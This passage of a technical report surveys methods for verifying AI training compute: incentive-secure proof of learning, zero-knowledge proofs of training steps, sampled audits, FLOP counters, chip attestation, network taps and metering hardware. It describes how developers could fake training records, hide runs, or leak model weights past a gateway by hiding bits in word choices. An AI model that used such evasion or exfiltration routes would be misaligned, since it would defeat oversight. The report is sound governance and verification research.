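### When cheating does not pay

Zhao and colleagues don't try to catch every false record. They try to ensure that a worker who wants to make money earns the most by training honestly. Suppose the worker has no competitors and honestly completes a share ρ of the training. Its expected profit is

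u(ρ) = Q(ρ)R − (1 − Q(ρ))γR − ρM

Here R is the reward, M is the cost of doing all the training, Q(ρ) is the chance of passing the check, and γR is the penalty for failing it. The scheme is "incentive-secure" if u(ρ) is lower than u(1) for every ρ below 1.

For example, suppose honest training costs $100 and earns a $200 reward, with no penalty for cheating. The run has 1,000 stages, and the verifier re-runs 10 of them at random. An honest worker makes a $100 profit. A worker who skips one stage saves 10 cents but has a 1% chance of losing the $200 reward, so its expected profit falls to $98.10. A worker who skips half the stages will almost certainly be caught and lose about $50.

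Zhao and colleagues proved that without penalties, the number of stages to check only has to grow with the logarithm of the total, and that with a penalty comparable to the reward, it can stay constant. They also replaced the 2021 tolerance with assigned random seeds, but seeds don't control how different machines round numbers. To handle rounding differences, they suggest high-precision arithmetic and a very small tolerance, so in practice the scheme must still either use one of the methods for exact repetition or allow a small margin for error.

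They tested the scheme on small image classifiers, using a single consumer GPU. Each run had 1,000 stages, and five verifiers checked between 1 and 50 stages each. Records in which every stage was false never passed, even when each verifier checked only one stage, but partly false records sometimes passed.

Verifiers need a reason to be honest too. If nobody cheats, a verifier can save money by approving all work without checking it, and once verifiers do that, cheating becomes profitable. Zhao and colleagues call this the Verifier's Dilemma. They proved that paying verifiers for a "pass" or "fail" verdict can't produce a stable situation in which everyone is honest.

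The proposed solution is to have the prover train some stages with one of two alternative seeds and to pay verifiers for identifying those stages. In the experiments, the prover marked a fifth of the stages this way. The marked stages are still real training, so they don't damage the model, and a verifier can't reliably identify them without re-running the training.

This kind of guarantee suits a market, where a worker has nothing to gain except the reward and the computation it saves. It gives much less assurance against a state or company that wants a forbidden model or needs to hide the data it used. In the example, falsifying one stage reduces the expected profit by about $2, or about 2% of the cost of training. A developer who values the false stage at more than that has a reason to cheat.

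Larger penalties help, but the amounts quickly become unrealistic. If the false stage were worth as much to the developer as the whole run cost, and the chance of detection were 1%, the penalty would have to be about 97 times the cost of training to deter the developer, or $9.7 billion for a $100 million run. A blockchain can collect a penalty only from money the worker has deposited in advance. A regulator can impose larger fines or withdraw a licence, but neither is much of a threat to a government training a model for its own use. To deter such a prover, the verifier has to check more stages or find evidence that doesn't depend on what the prover could lose.

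## Proving training steps without revealing the model

A verifier who repeats part of a training run sees the developer's data and weights, and must do as much computation per step as the developer did. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. The prover does extra computation to produce a short piece of data that anyone can use to check that a statement is true without learning anything else. For a single training step, the statement could be that training on a committed batch of data turns one committed set of weights into another.

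Such a proof relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, not on what the prover stands to lose, so it is as convincing from a hostile government as from a hired worker. The drawback is the extra computation the prover must do. Researchers have proved single training steps for language models with up to 13 billion weights, but those were fine-tuning steps that changed only a small set of added weights. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 1.2 million steps, each of which changed all 405 billion weights.

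### Turning a training step into equations

The prover first rewrites the computation as a list of simple equations, called constraints, that use only addition and multiplication. Suppose a model has one weight w and predicts wx for an input x. If the correct answer is t and the learning rate is 1, a training step consists of four constraints:

p = w · x

e = p − t

g = e · x

w′ = w − g

Here p is the prediction, e is the error, g is the gradient and w′ is the new weight. If w = 2, x = 3 and t = 7, then p = 6, e = −1, g = −3 and w′ = 5. The prover keeps these numbers secret and publishes only commitments to w, x, t and w′. It must then prove that it knows numbers that match the commitments and satisfy all four equations.

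The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, which contains the whole numbers from 0 to q − 1 for some large prime q. Each result is replaced by its remainder on division by q. This arithmetic never rounds, so the order of addition doesn't affect the sum.

A real training step has far too many constraints for the verifier to check one by one, so the prover encodes the step's numbers as a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points, so if the verifier picks a random point from a field of q numbers, a false polynomial passes with probability at most d/q. For a degree of one million and a field of about 2^254 numbers, that probability is less than 10^−70.

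The prover must commit to the polynomial before it learns which point the verifier will pick. The two parties can avoid exchanging messages if the prover calculates the point by hashing its own commitments. The hash gives the prover no practical way to choose a convenient point. Random masking keeps the values the prover reveals from giving away the weights or data.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, list four properties that such a system needs:

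- Completeness: an honest prover can always convince the verifier.
- Soundness: a false statement has a negligible chance of passing.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true.
- Succinctness: the size of the proof and the time to check it grow more slowly than the computation.

### Why a matrix product is cheap to check

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and there is a way to check a matrix product without repeating it. Suppose the prover claims that AB = C. In Freivalds' algorithm, the verifier picks a random vector r and checks whether

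A(Br) = Cr

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and let r be (2, 3). The correct C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Br is (28, 38), so A(Br) is (104, 236), and Cr is also (104, 236). If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, Cr would be (104, 239) and the check would fail.

Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications by the ordinary method, while this check takes 3n². For n = 16,384, the width of Llama 3.1 405B's layers, the check takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications. It accepts a wrong product with probability at most 1/q.

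Proof systems reduce the verifier's work further with the sumcheck protocol, which verifies a very long sum in relatively few rounds. In each round the verifier replaces one variable with a random number, and after the last round it checks only a single point. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that would take 42 rounds for matrices of this size.

These shortcuts save work for the verifier, but the prover still has to do the whole multiplication and commit to the numbers involved. The commitments can take longer than the rest of the proof. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion weights, Liao and colleagues' system spent 554 seconds on commitments and 249 seconds on everything else.

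### Exponentials and rounding

Some parts of a neural network are harder to express as additions and multiplications. The softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, uses exponentials. The prover shows that each input and its exponential appear as a pair in a public table, instead of calculating the exponential inside the proof. A single table covering every possible input would be enormous, so Liao and colleagues split each input into five digits, look up each digit in a table of 65,536 entries, and multiply the results. This works because e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b.

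Even with tables, these functions take up much of the proving time. Liang and colleagues timed the parts of a proof for four language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. The proofs took 41 to 59 seconds, and softmax accounted for 56 to 64% of that time. Most of the large matrix products involving the model's weights took 4 to 6 seconds in total.

Rounding causes a more basic problem, because finite fields contain only whole numbers. The usual solution is fixed-point arithmetic, in which the prover multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds the result. With a scale of 2^14, or 16,384, the number 0.1 becomes 1,638. The proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU does in floating point.

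*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses fixed-point arithmetic and allows results to differ within a declared error budget. With this method, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, stayed within 2 to 3% of the value for ordinary fine-tuning. Allowing a tolerance made the 2021 scheme vulnerable, but here the developer must declare the limits in advance.

The alternative is to prove the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic, including every rounding. Freivalds' check then no longer works, because computing A(Br) and computing Cr involve different orders of addition and different rounding, so even a correct product would usually fail. The prover also has to split each number into its sign, exponent and digits and prove that the rounding was correct. Peigné and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and the addition that follows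 it.

One matrix product in a Llama 3.1 405B layer, with 2,048 tokens, comes to about 5 × 10^13 constraints. At the assumed proving speed, 1,024 GPUs would take almost 14 hours to prove it. A single GPU running at the speed Meta reported could do the multiplication itself in about 3 milliseconds.

Training entirely in integers would remove this difficulty. Current chips can multiply 8-bit integers and add the results without rounding, but Peigné and colleagues know of no frontier model pre-trained using only integers.

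### What researchers have proved so far

In 2023, Garg and colleagues published what Liang and colleagues call the first practical protocols for proving training, but they covered only logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Later systems, including ZKAudit and Kaizen (both 2024), proved training steps for image classifiers with millions of weights. Sun and Zhang's *zkDL* (2023) proved an update of an eight-layer network with 10 million weights in under a second. Liao and colleagues then proved steps for language models with billions of weights, using a system that appeared at a 2026 security conference as VeriLoRA.

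| System | Model | Time to prove | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 600 s in total | 350 MB | 30 s |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million | 328 s per step | 9 KB | 6 ms |
| *zkDL* | Eight-layer network, 10 million | Under 1 s per step | – | – |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10.1 million | 882 s per step | 1.63 MB | 130 ms |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model with LoRA | 17–31 s per step | 4–6 MB for the final proof | Under 200 ms |
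| Liao and colleagues | OPT-13B with LoRA, 13 billion | 249 s per step | 233 MB of commitments | 3.7 s |

The figures for Garg and colleagues, ZKAudit and Kaizen come from Liang and colleagues' comparison. Commitments took extra time in at least three cases: 3,690 seconds for Garg and colleagues, 218 for Kaizen and 554 for OPT-13B. The systems also used different networks, batches and hardware, so the table doesn't show which method is fastest, or that *zkDL* is 900 times faster than Kaizen.

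The models grew from about a thousand weights to 13 billion, but the amount of training in each proof did not grow to match. Liao and colleagues prove the prediction and gradient calculations through the whole model, although only the LoRA weights change, but their timings are for a batch of one example. If every step took as long as theirs, including the commitments, one GPU would need about 93 days to prove 10,000 steps.

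Long runs would also leave the verifier with thousands of separate proofs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* combines them by recursion. The prover proves that two earlier proofs are valid, then combines the resulting proof with another, and repeats this until one proof is left. Combining 10,000 step proofs takes 14 rounds of pairing, and many of the pairs can be processed at the same time. The final proof is small and quick to check, but the prover still has to prove every step. At 17 to 31 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take a single prover two to four days.

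According to Peigné and colleagues, Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs of full training runs would multiply the computation by about 500,000. At that rate, a one-minute training run would take almost a year to prove on the same hardware, and Llama's 67-day run would take about 92,000 years.

Liang and colleagues get around this by leaving the training out of the proof. The developer commits to a finished model, the verifier chooses some test text, and the developer proves what loss the model has on it. For a model with 13 billion weights, the method would take an estimated 131 seconds, based on timings of the individual operations, regardless of how long the training was. But it can't support a compute claim, because someone who stole the model could prove the same loss without having done any training.

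### Proving a random sample of a large run

The 2026 design by Peigné and colleagues keeps the GPU's floating-point arithmetic but proves only randomly chosen parts of the run. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash:

h = H(H(S) ∥ R(data) ∥ R(W_0))

H is a hash function, R is a Merkle root, ∥ means joining end to end, and W_0 is the starting weights. S is a complete description of one training step. It lists the operations in each layer, the number formats, the order of addition, how the GPUs share the work, and how to draw each batch from the data. The developer keeps S secret, so a verifier could infer little more about the model's design than its number of layers and rough size. Baker and colleagues had expected proofs to reveal the architecture.

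The verifier then picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them, starting from W_0, and proves that the step followed S. The developer can't prepare this step in advance because it learns which examples to use only after publishing the hash. The proof shows that S describes a training program the developer can run, but not that the developer used that program for the rest of training.

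The developer commits to intermediate results as training proceeds. At every step, it publishes Merkle roots for six sets of numbers in each layer: the layer's input and output, and four sets from the attention calculation. For Llama's 126 layers, that is 756 roots per step. The roots go into a hash chain, in which each entry depends on the one before, so changing an old entry would change all the later ones. Devices outside the developer's control also hash the traffic between servers, which provides independent evidence that the computation took place.

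The verifier picks a secret random seed before training and commits to it. When the training ends, it signs the last entry in the chain and only then reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and numbers to check. For each selected step, the developer:

1. loads the stored weights and repeats the calculation on its own GPUs
2. proves that the numbers it obtained belong to the Merkle roots it published during training
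3. proves that each selected number follows from its inputs, including the rounding

To check one entry in a large matrix product, the proof uses a row of 16,384 inputs and a column of 16,384 weights. At 90 constraints per pair, the proof needs about 1.5 million constraints for that entry. The verifier doesn't see the row, the column or the result.

If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss all of them is 0.99^4,605, or less than 10^−20. Sampling reduces the estimated proof for a full Llama step from 5.5 × 10^18 constraints to 2.6 × 10^13. To be as sure of catching errors in 0.1% of the entries, the verifier would have to check ten times as many.

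This method would almost never detect a single wrong number, but that hardly matters for a compute claim. One layer's output for 2,048 tokens has about 34 million entries, so 4,605 checks would find a single wrong entry about 0.014% of the time.

### A counter for training compute

The design can also enforce a limit on compute. Before training, the developer adds a maximum to its published commitment. Every step proof then includes a running total:

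F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(S, t)

F(t) is the number of FLOP up to step t, and F_step is the number that step t requires according to S. The proof is valid only if F(t) is no larger than the maximum. Computing and checking F(t) adds only one addition and one comparison to a step proof, which is almost no extra work.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a step with 16 million tokens takes about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the counter would allow about 257,000 such steps. The developer couldn't produce a valid proof for any later step.

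The counter measures model FLOP, because it works out the total from the description of a step instead of observing the chips. It could therefore undercount if the real run had a larger model, more data or more steps than the developer declared. Peigné and colleagues describe a separate check for each case:

- In a wider model, the weight matrices have different dimensions from those in S, so a single request to open the committed weights exposes the difference.
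- In a deeper model, the gradients recorded for the last declared layer don't match the ones S would produce.
- If the developer trained on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the inputs expose this with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Two checks give a 99% chance of catching ten times as much data. For twice as much it takes 7 checks, and for 10% more it takes 49.
- If there were extra steps, the devices on the network would record more exchanges between servers than the hash chain has steps.

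They estimate that an audit limited to these questions would cost $15,000 to $25,000. It would be much cheaper than a general audit because large increases in compute leave obvious signs. The last check requires independent evidence from the network, since a developer could omit extra steps from its own chain.

The counter also starts at zero regardless of what the starting weights, W_0, contain. The basic design fixes these weights but doesn't prove that they were random, so they could include earlier training. Peigné and colleagues list proof of where the weights came from as a later upgrade. Choi and colleagues' method of generating the starting weights from a seed could help, because the verifier could then require a proof that W_0 came from the public generator.

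### What they measured and what they estimated

Nobody has built the complete system yet. Peigné and colleagues measured some of the training overhead, but most of the main figures are estimates.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% extra time | Measured on eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 1.6–3.3% extra time | Trial version of the software |
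| The same, with better software | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate |
| Total burden on training | About 2–10% | Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Proving speed | 1 million constraints per second per GPU | Assumption |
| Combined proof | About 200 KB | Estimate |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimate |

The total assumes the better hashing software. With the trial version, the range would be about 3 to 11.5%. The total also leaves out any slowdown in communication that may occur when GPUs split individual matrices between them.

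The estimates of proving time and cost are less certain. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that their proving speed may be optimistic, and that a multiplication could take 50 to 150 constraints instead of 90. With these assumptions, proving one full training step would take 1,024 GPUs about 7 hours and cost $14,000.

That step covers only 2,048 tokens, which one GPU could train on in about 12 seconds at the speed Meta reported. The proof would therefore take roughly two million times as much GPU time as the training, which is no better than Baker and colleagues' factor of 500,000. The low total in the 2026 design comes from proving very few steps, so it isn't evidence that proving a whole run now takes 100,000 times less computation.

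Proofs for real batches would also take longer. Late in Llama's training, each step processed 16 million tokens, and every entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over all of them. On the same assumptions, a full-step proof would need roughly 200 times as many constraints and cost about $3 million. The developer might avoid much of this by committing to partial sums, which the verifier could also sample.

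For a run costing $100 million, Peigné and colleagues propose the following audit, again using their estimates for 2,048 tokens:

| Check | Number | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, in one direction | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 10 | $140,000 |

Altogether this costs about $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget. But their main calculation of how reliably an audit catches cheating assumes 1,000 sampled steps. If 1% of the steps were false, 1,000 full-step checks would miss them all about once in 23,000 audits, while ten would miss them all 90% of the time. The cheaper checks make detection more likely, but each covers a small part of a step, so how much they help depends on how much of a false step is wrong. Checking 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million, more than the entire estimated burden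 on training.

Storage limits the audit too. Peigné and colleagues suggest keeping the weights from the latest 100 steps, which for Llama would take 81 terabytes and cover about 8 minutes of training at its average speed. Weights from all 1.2 million steps would take almost a million terabytes. To check older steps after training, a verifier would have to let the developer recreate them from saved checkpoints. Otherwise, the verifier has to divide the run into short windows and finish checking each one before the developer deletes its weights. If the developer can't produce a selected step, the audit fails.

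### Whether anyone has proved backpropagation

Backpropagation calculates gradients by working backwards from the loss through each layer. *zkDL* and Kaizen demonstrated zero-knowledge proofs of it for networks with about 10 million weights, and Liao and colleagues proved gradient calculations through models with up to 13 billion. Peigné and colleagues cite *zkDL* and Liao and colleagues' work in their overview of open problems, but they also write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with at least a million weights, which is wrong as worded.

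In their detailed description of the problem, they claim more narrowly that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. The earlier systems are consistent with this claim because *zkDL* and Kaizen didn't prove language model training, and Liao and colleagues used fixed-point numbers and changed only the LoRA weights.

Peigné and colleagues propose a first test on a transformer, the type of network most language models use, with at least a million weights. The proof would have to reproduce the GPU's gradients bit for bit. They call this the riskiest milestone in their plan, because a fundamental obstacle here would force them to redesign the protocol.

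It is one of 13 open problems. Two others are also critical to the schedule. One is to write faster software for attention gradients that always adds in the same order. The other is to work out how the data on the network correspond to the numbers in the model. A test for floating-point matrix products that needs less computation could shrink the largest part of the proving work by a factor of 10 to 100, but nobody knows whether one exists. Recent theoretical work on sumcheck protocols that tolerate small errors may offer a way to construct it.

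Hardware faults complicate exact checks. GPUs occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, and Peigné and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run the size of Llama's. A verifier who selects one of them can't tell from the wrong number alone whether the developer cheated. Rejecting every error could fail an honest developer, but accepting occasional errors would let a dishonest one blame the hardware.

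The design so far covers only dense pre-training, in which every token passes through all of the model's weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the proof would also have to show that each token went to the right experts. For reinforcement learning, it would have to show how the model produced its attempts and how the developer scored them. Training across several data centres raises further problems, because different organisations may control the connections between them. Peigné and colleagues expect to add these cases without replacing the basic design, but many frontier developers would need at least one of these extensions before they could use the design.

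### What a sample leaves unproved

If one of Llama's 1.2 million steps is false and the verifier checks 1,000 of them, it has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of selecting the false one. Even then, it may not select the numbers that are wrong. The proofs for the selected numbers are cryptographically secure, but they don't cover the rest of the run.

A proof of the full run would remove this gap, though only for the run the developer declares. If every operation in every step had a proof, and each step began with the weights the previous one produced, a single false update would invalidate the final proof. Recursion could still keep that proof short. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* takes this approach for fine-tuning, within its declared error budget, but at current proving speeds the approach is far too slow for pre-training a frontier model.

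Peigné and colleagues also consider an intermediate option, a recursive proof that includes every step but checks only a sample of the numbers within each one. Every step would then be at least partly checked, though small errors within a step could still be missed. This would help more with claims about training data than with compute limits, for which the added assurance may not be worth the extra computation.

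## Evidence from chips and networks

In the schemes described so far, the prover writes the record, so it could try to fabricate a consistent record of training that never took place. Peigné and colleagues guard against this by having a device outside the prover's control hash some of the numbers the record covers as they travel between servers.

Independent evidence could come from the training chip, if its manufacturer built it to sign statements that its owner can't forge. It could also come from a device that the verifier attaches to the network cables, or from a new component designed for verification. Chips that sign statements are already on sale, but the statements don't include how much computation the chip did. Engineers could build network devices from existing parts, and new components could in principle count operations directly, but both are still at the design stage.

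### What a chip can vouch for

Trusted execution starts when the chip powers up:

1. The chip runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed in its circuits. This program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of software and loads it only if the signature is valid. That software checks the next piece in the same way. Engineers call this secure boot.
2. The chip hashes each piece of software as it loads, and stores the hashes where later software can't change them. These hashes are called measurements.
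3. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs its measurements together with this number, using a secret key that belongs to that chip alone.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with those of approved software. The random number stops the prover from sending an old answer.

The signed answer is an attestation. A trusted execution environment also isolates the program while it runs, so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. This isolation could satisfy the assumption behind Liu and Sharma's training logs, that the prover can't tamper with the program that writes them.

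Nvidia offers this protection on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs under the name confidential computing. The GPU's attestation identifies the chip and covers its firmware and settings. The training program starts on the server's main processor, which needs its own attestation. Neither attestation records how many operations the GPU performed. An attested training program could count its own steps and sign the total, which would support a claim that training used at least a certain amount of compute. But the count would exclude anything the owner ran on the same GPU before or afterwards.

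Nvidia's H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and power. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them the weakest basis for metering computation when the chip's owner is hostile. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that both the GPU and its host computer may be untrustworthy. It proposes test computations, some modelled on proof of work, whose timing and memory use indicate how busy the GPU is. These tests could show that a supposedly idle GPU is working, but they don't measure the total computation in a training run.

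A large training run also uses thousands of chips, and the verifier needs to know which ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests encrypting the links between chips. This could help verify how a cluster is connected and, if a regulator required it, limit how many chips can work together.

Confidential computing is hard to run at full speed on current hardware. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (last updated April 2026), Cankaya judged that Nvidia's version was not yet mature enough for production training. Hopper GPUs pass encrypted data through an intermediate buffer, which slows transfers. Blackwell can encrypt data on the link itself, but only if the server's main processor supports the same standard. Cankaya expected fast encryption between servers to require Nvidia's Rubin generation or later.

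A more basic difficulty is that the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and everyone in its supply chain. A regulator in the manufacturer's own country might accept that, but a rival government probably wouldn't. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a working draft of a verification system for rival states, describes an attack that changes only the chemical treatment of the silicon. The chip's layout stays the same, so the change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. A reader of the draft replied that statistical tests on the chip's random numbers would expose this particular attack. The draft argues more broadly that arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

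### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. On optical fibre, the tap can be a splitter, a piece of glass that diverts perhaps 5 or 10% of the light to a second fibre. A splitter contains no software or logic, so both sides can inspect it.

The easiest place to tap is where the data centre connects to the outside world, because relatively little data passes through. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, had proposed "digital perimeters" that commit to a cluster's traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, worked out a design for such a boundary, which they call the Secure Gateway Device. It handles outgoing traffic as follows:

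1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the prover could use to hide a message. Where it needs random values, a device from each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. Neither side can control the result.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
3. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything sent, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else left the building.
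4. The prover stores the original traffic. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the prover loads the matching data into a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same traffic.

If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one.

Each side relies on its own devices and uses splitters to watch the other's, so the design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. But it needs guards, cameras or inspections to make sure that the data centre has no other connection to the outside world. Cankaya and colleagues mention radio signals, power lines and heat as ways around the gateway, but leave blocking them to others.

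One estimate is for 100,000 GPUs that each answer users' requests at 2,000 tokens per second. With about 200 bytes of packaging per token, they would produce 40 gigabytes of traffic per second. Storing a year of it would take 1,260 petabytes, and storing a separate hash for every token would take another 200 petabytes. Hard drives for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. These figures are deliberately pessimistic, and hashing longer stretches of traffic or storing it more compactly could reduce them by orders of magnitude.

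Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at 39 megabits per second, while the traffic in their example would be about 320 gigabits per second. They point out that other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and that stock exchanges use similar hardware to record trades. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

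The estimates are for a data centre that serves users, not one that trains models. At the edge of a training cluster, the gateway could record the data going in and the finished weights coming out, but it wouldn't count the training steps. It can't stop a hidden run, but it can make it harder to get the result out of the cluster.

It is uncertain how much harder it is to smuggle data out through a gateway. An operator can hide information in a model's answers by choosing between words when small rounding differences could explain either choice. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this can hide about 0.1 bits per token when the verifier checks answers by re-execution with some tolerance. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs at full load could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B's weights in less than two days. Exact repetition of the answers could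 push that rate towards zero. In a research note, Cankaya roughly estimates a rate of only 100 bits per second for a well-constrained gateway, at which the same weights would take about 2,000 years. Because these estimates differ so widely, a verifier can't yet rely on the gateway alone.

### Sampling traffic during training

To check training itself, the verifier has to tap the links inside the data centre, over which GPUs exchange gradients. These gradients are good evidence because each one depends on the weights and data at its training step, and a different computation is extremely unlikely to produce the same gradient.

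There is far too much of this traffic to store. In Cankaya's example, the links from one unit of 256 GPUs to the other units can carry about 205 terabits per second. He proposes putting a splitter on every link but recording only one link at a time. An optical switch selects the link at random, so the prover can't predict which messages the verifier will capture. A 0.01% sample is about 20 gigabits per second, which a single programmable chip could process.

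The developer labels each message with its job, training step and layer, which adds almost nothing to its size. To check a captured gradient, the secure facility loads the declared checkpoint and data and repeats the relevant part of the step. If the training is bit-exact, comparing hashes is enough. Otherwise the tap has to store the captured numbers themselves, which makes it a more attractive target for spies.

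| Where the taps go | What they record | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Requests, answers, files in and out | Under 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Datasets read, checkpoints saved and loaded | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between GPUs | Random samples of gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% |

These are Cankaya's estimates. The higher figures for links between GPUs apply when the verifier taps closer to the chips, where many cables use a type of fibre that is hard to split. Even on suitable fibre, the splitter weakens the signal. Data from Meta's network show that some links already receive much weaker light than others, so a splitter would probably make the weakest links fail more often. A brief failure on one link can interrupt an entire training run.

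Peigné and colleagues propose a substitute that developers could adopt sooner. Many servers already have network cards with their own processors, and these cards could hash the traffic and attest to the software that does the hashing. The verifier would then have to trust the card's manufacturer and firmware. Peigné and colleagues suggest this for early adopters, but say that a system meant to withstand well-resourced adversaries needs taps that the auditor owns.

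Encryption could interfere with checks at both the gateway and the internal taps. The prover can normally keep the encryption keys and decrypt the recorded traffic later for the secure facility. But a trusted execution environment is designed to hide those keys from the prover, so the traffic may be impossible to decrypt. A data centre that adopts the strongest form of chip protection could therefore become harder to check with taps. This mainly concerns Nvidia's plans, since AI chips from Google, Amazon and AMD don't encrypt chip-to-chip links.

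### Traffic that never reaches a tap

GPUs in the same server exchange data over copper wires or circuit boards, so this traffic doesn't cross the optical network. A splitter can't copy an electrical signal, so the tap would have to read the signal and convert it to digital form, which takes complex electronics at current speeds. Cankaya considers either redesigning the switch chip that connects the GPUs or inserting a signal repeater that also makes a copy. Both need the manufacturer's cooperation and at least a year of preparation, and the repeater delays the signal by about 60 nanoseconds on each pass.

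The blind spot is growing as manufacturers connect more GPUs with copper. Nvidia's NVL72 system joins 72 GPUs in one rack, and a version with 576 is planned. At the speed Meta reported for its H100s, 72 GPUs would need about 11 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and 576 would need about 17 months. The GPUs in these racks are faster than H100s, which would shorten those times, but hiding a run of that size in a single rack would still be slow.

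Google's systems are harder to monitor with network taps. More than 9,000 of its TPU chips can work together in one pod, connected by copper and a kind of two-way optical link that is unusually hard to split. At the same speed per chip, 9,000 chips would perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Taps that covered only the links between pods would miss a training run done entirely within one pod.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests checking the machines' memory as well. The verifier requests random parts of the data a server supposedly holds and measures how quickly they arrive, since fetching them from elsewhere usually takes longer. The verifier could also fill all the memory with random data and check that it stays there, which would leave no room for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state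 drives would take hours. These tests could clear a machine before an inspection or detect a model that shouldn't be there, but they don't measure how much computation took place between tests.

### Parts built for verification

The most direct solution is to build a meter into the hardware. One group of proposals, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), pairs each AI chip with a guarantee processor and puts both in a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip, keeps a running count of FLOP, and can enforce rules such as a limit on the total.

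In the version that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls an interlock, the guarantee processor sits on the AI chip's data path. The verifier can then check the data at the chip's boundary without having to trust what happens inside. The report describes a modified network card as a promising way to build this, since the card already handles traffic between the chip and other machines.

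*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares FlexHEG with an alternative by James Petrie, who proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the AI chip. Each block has an allowance that falls as the chip computes, and when the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of these blocks, whereas defeating FlexHEG's single guarantee processor defeats the whole system. However, the processor is easier to enclose than blocks exposed across the chip's surface. Nobody has published an estimate of how much sending all of a chip's data through the guarantee processor would slow the chip.

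Petrie has also proposed a chiplet, a small separate piece of silicon, that monitors traffic to the chip's memory. A GPU has to read a large model's weights from memory even when it isn't communicating with other machines, so the chiplet could record activity that network taps miss.

All of these parts need protection from their owner, who has physical possession of them and can practise attacks on identical copies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the enclosure is secure enough if nobody can open it without leaving signs that an inspector would find, as with the seals the International Atomic Energy Agency puts on nuclear material. Researchers who propose security measures for rival states are less confident in seals alone, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will have to watch the equipment for the foreseeable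 future.

### How long new silicon would take

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. It cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues of 18 months to 4 years for development by leading chip companies, then 4 years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which applies the same categories to the use of finished models, gives a timeline of roughly 5 to 10 years for "requires R&D".

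Peigné and colleagues estimate that custom silicon would take six to ten years, from specification through manufacturing and certification to installation across whole clusters, compared with about 36 months for their own cryptographic system. This comparison favours their system because the 36 months end with a proof of concept, while the six to ten years include full deployment. Aarne and colleagues' figures suggest that development alone could take as little as 18 months for a metering chip.

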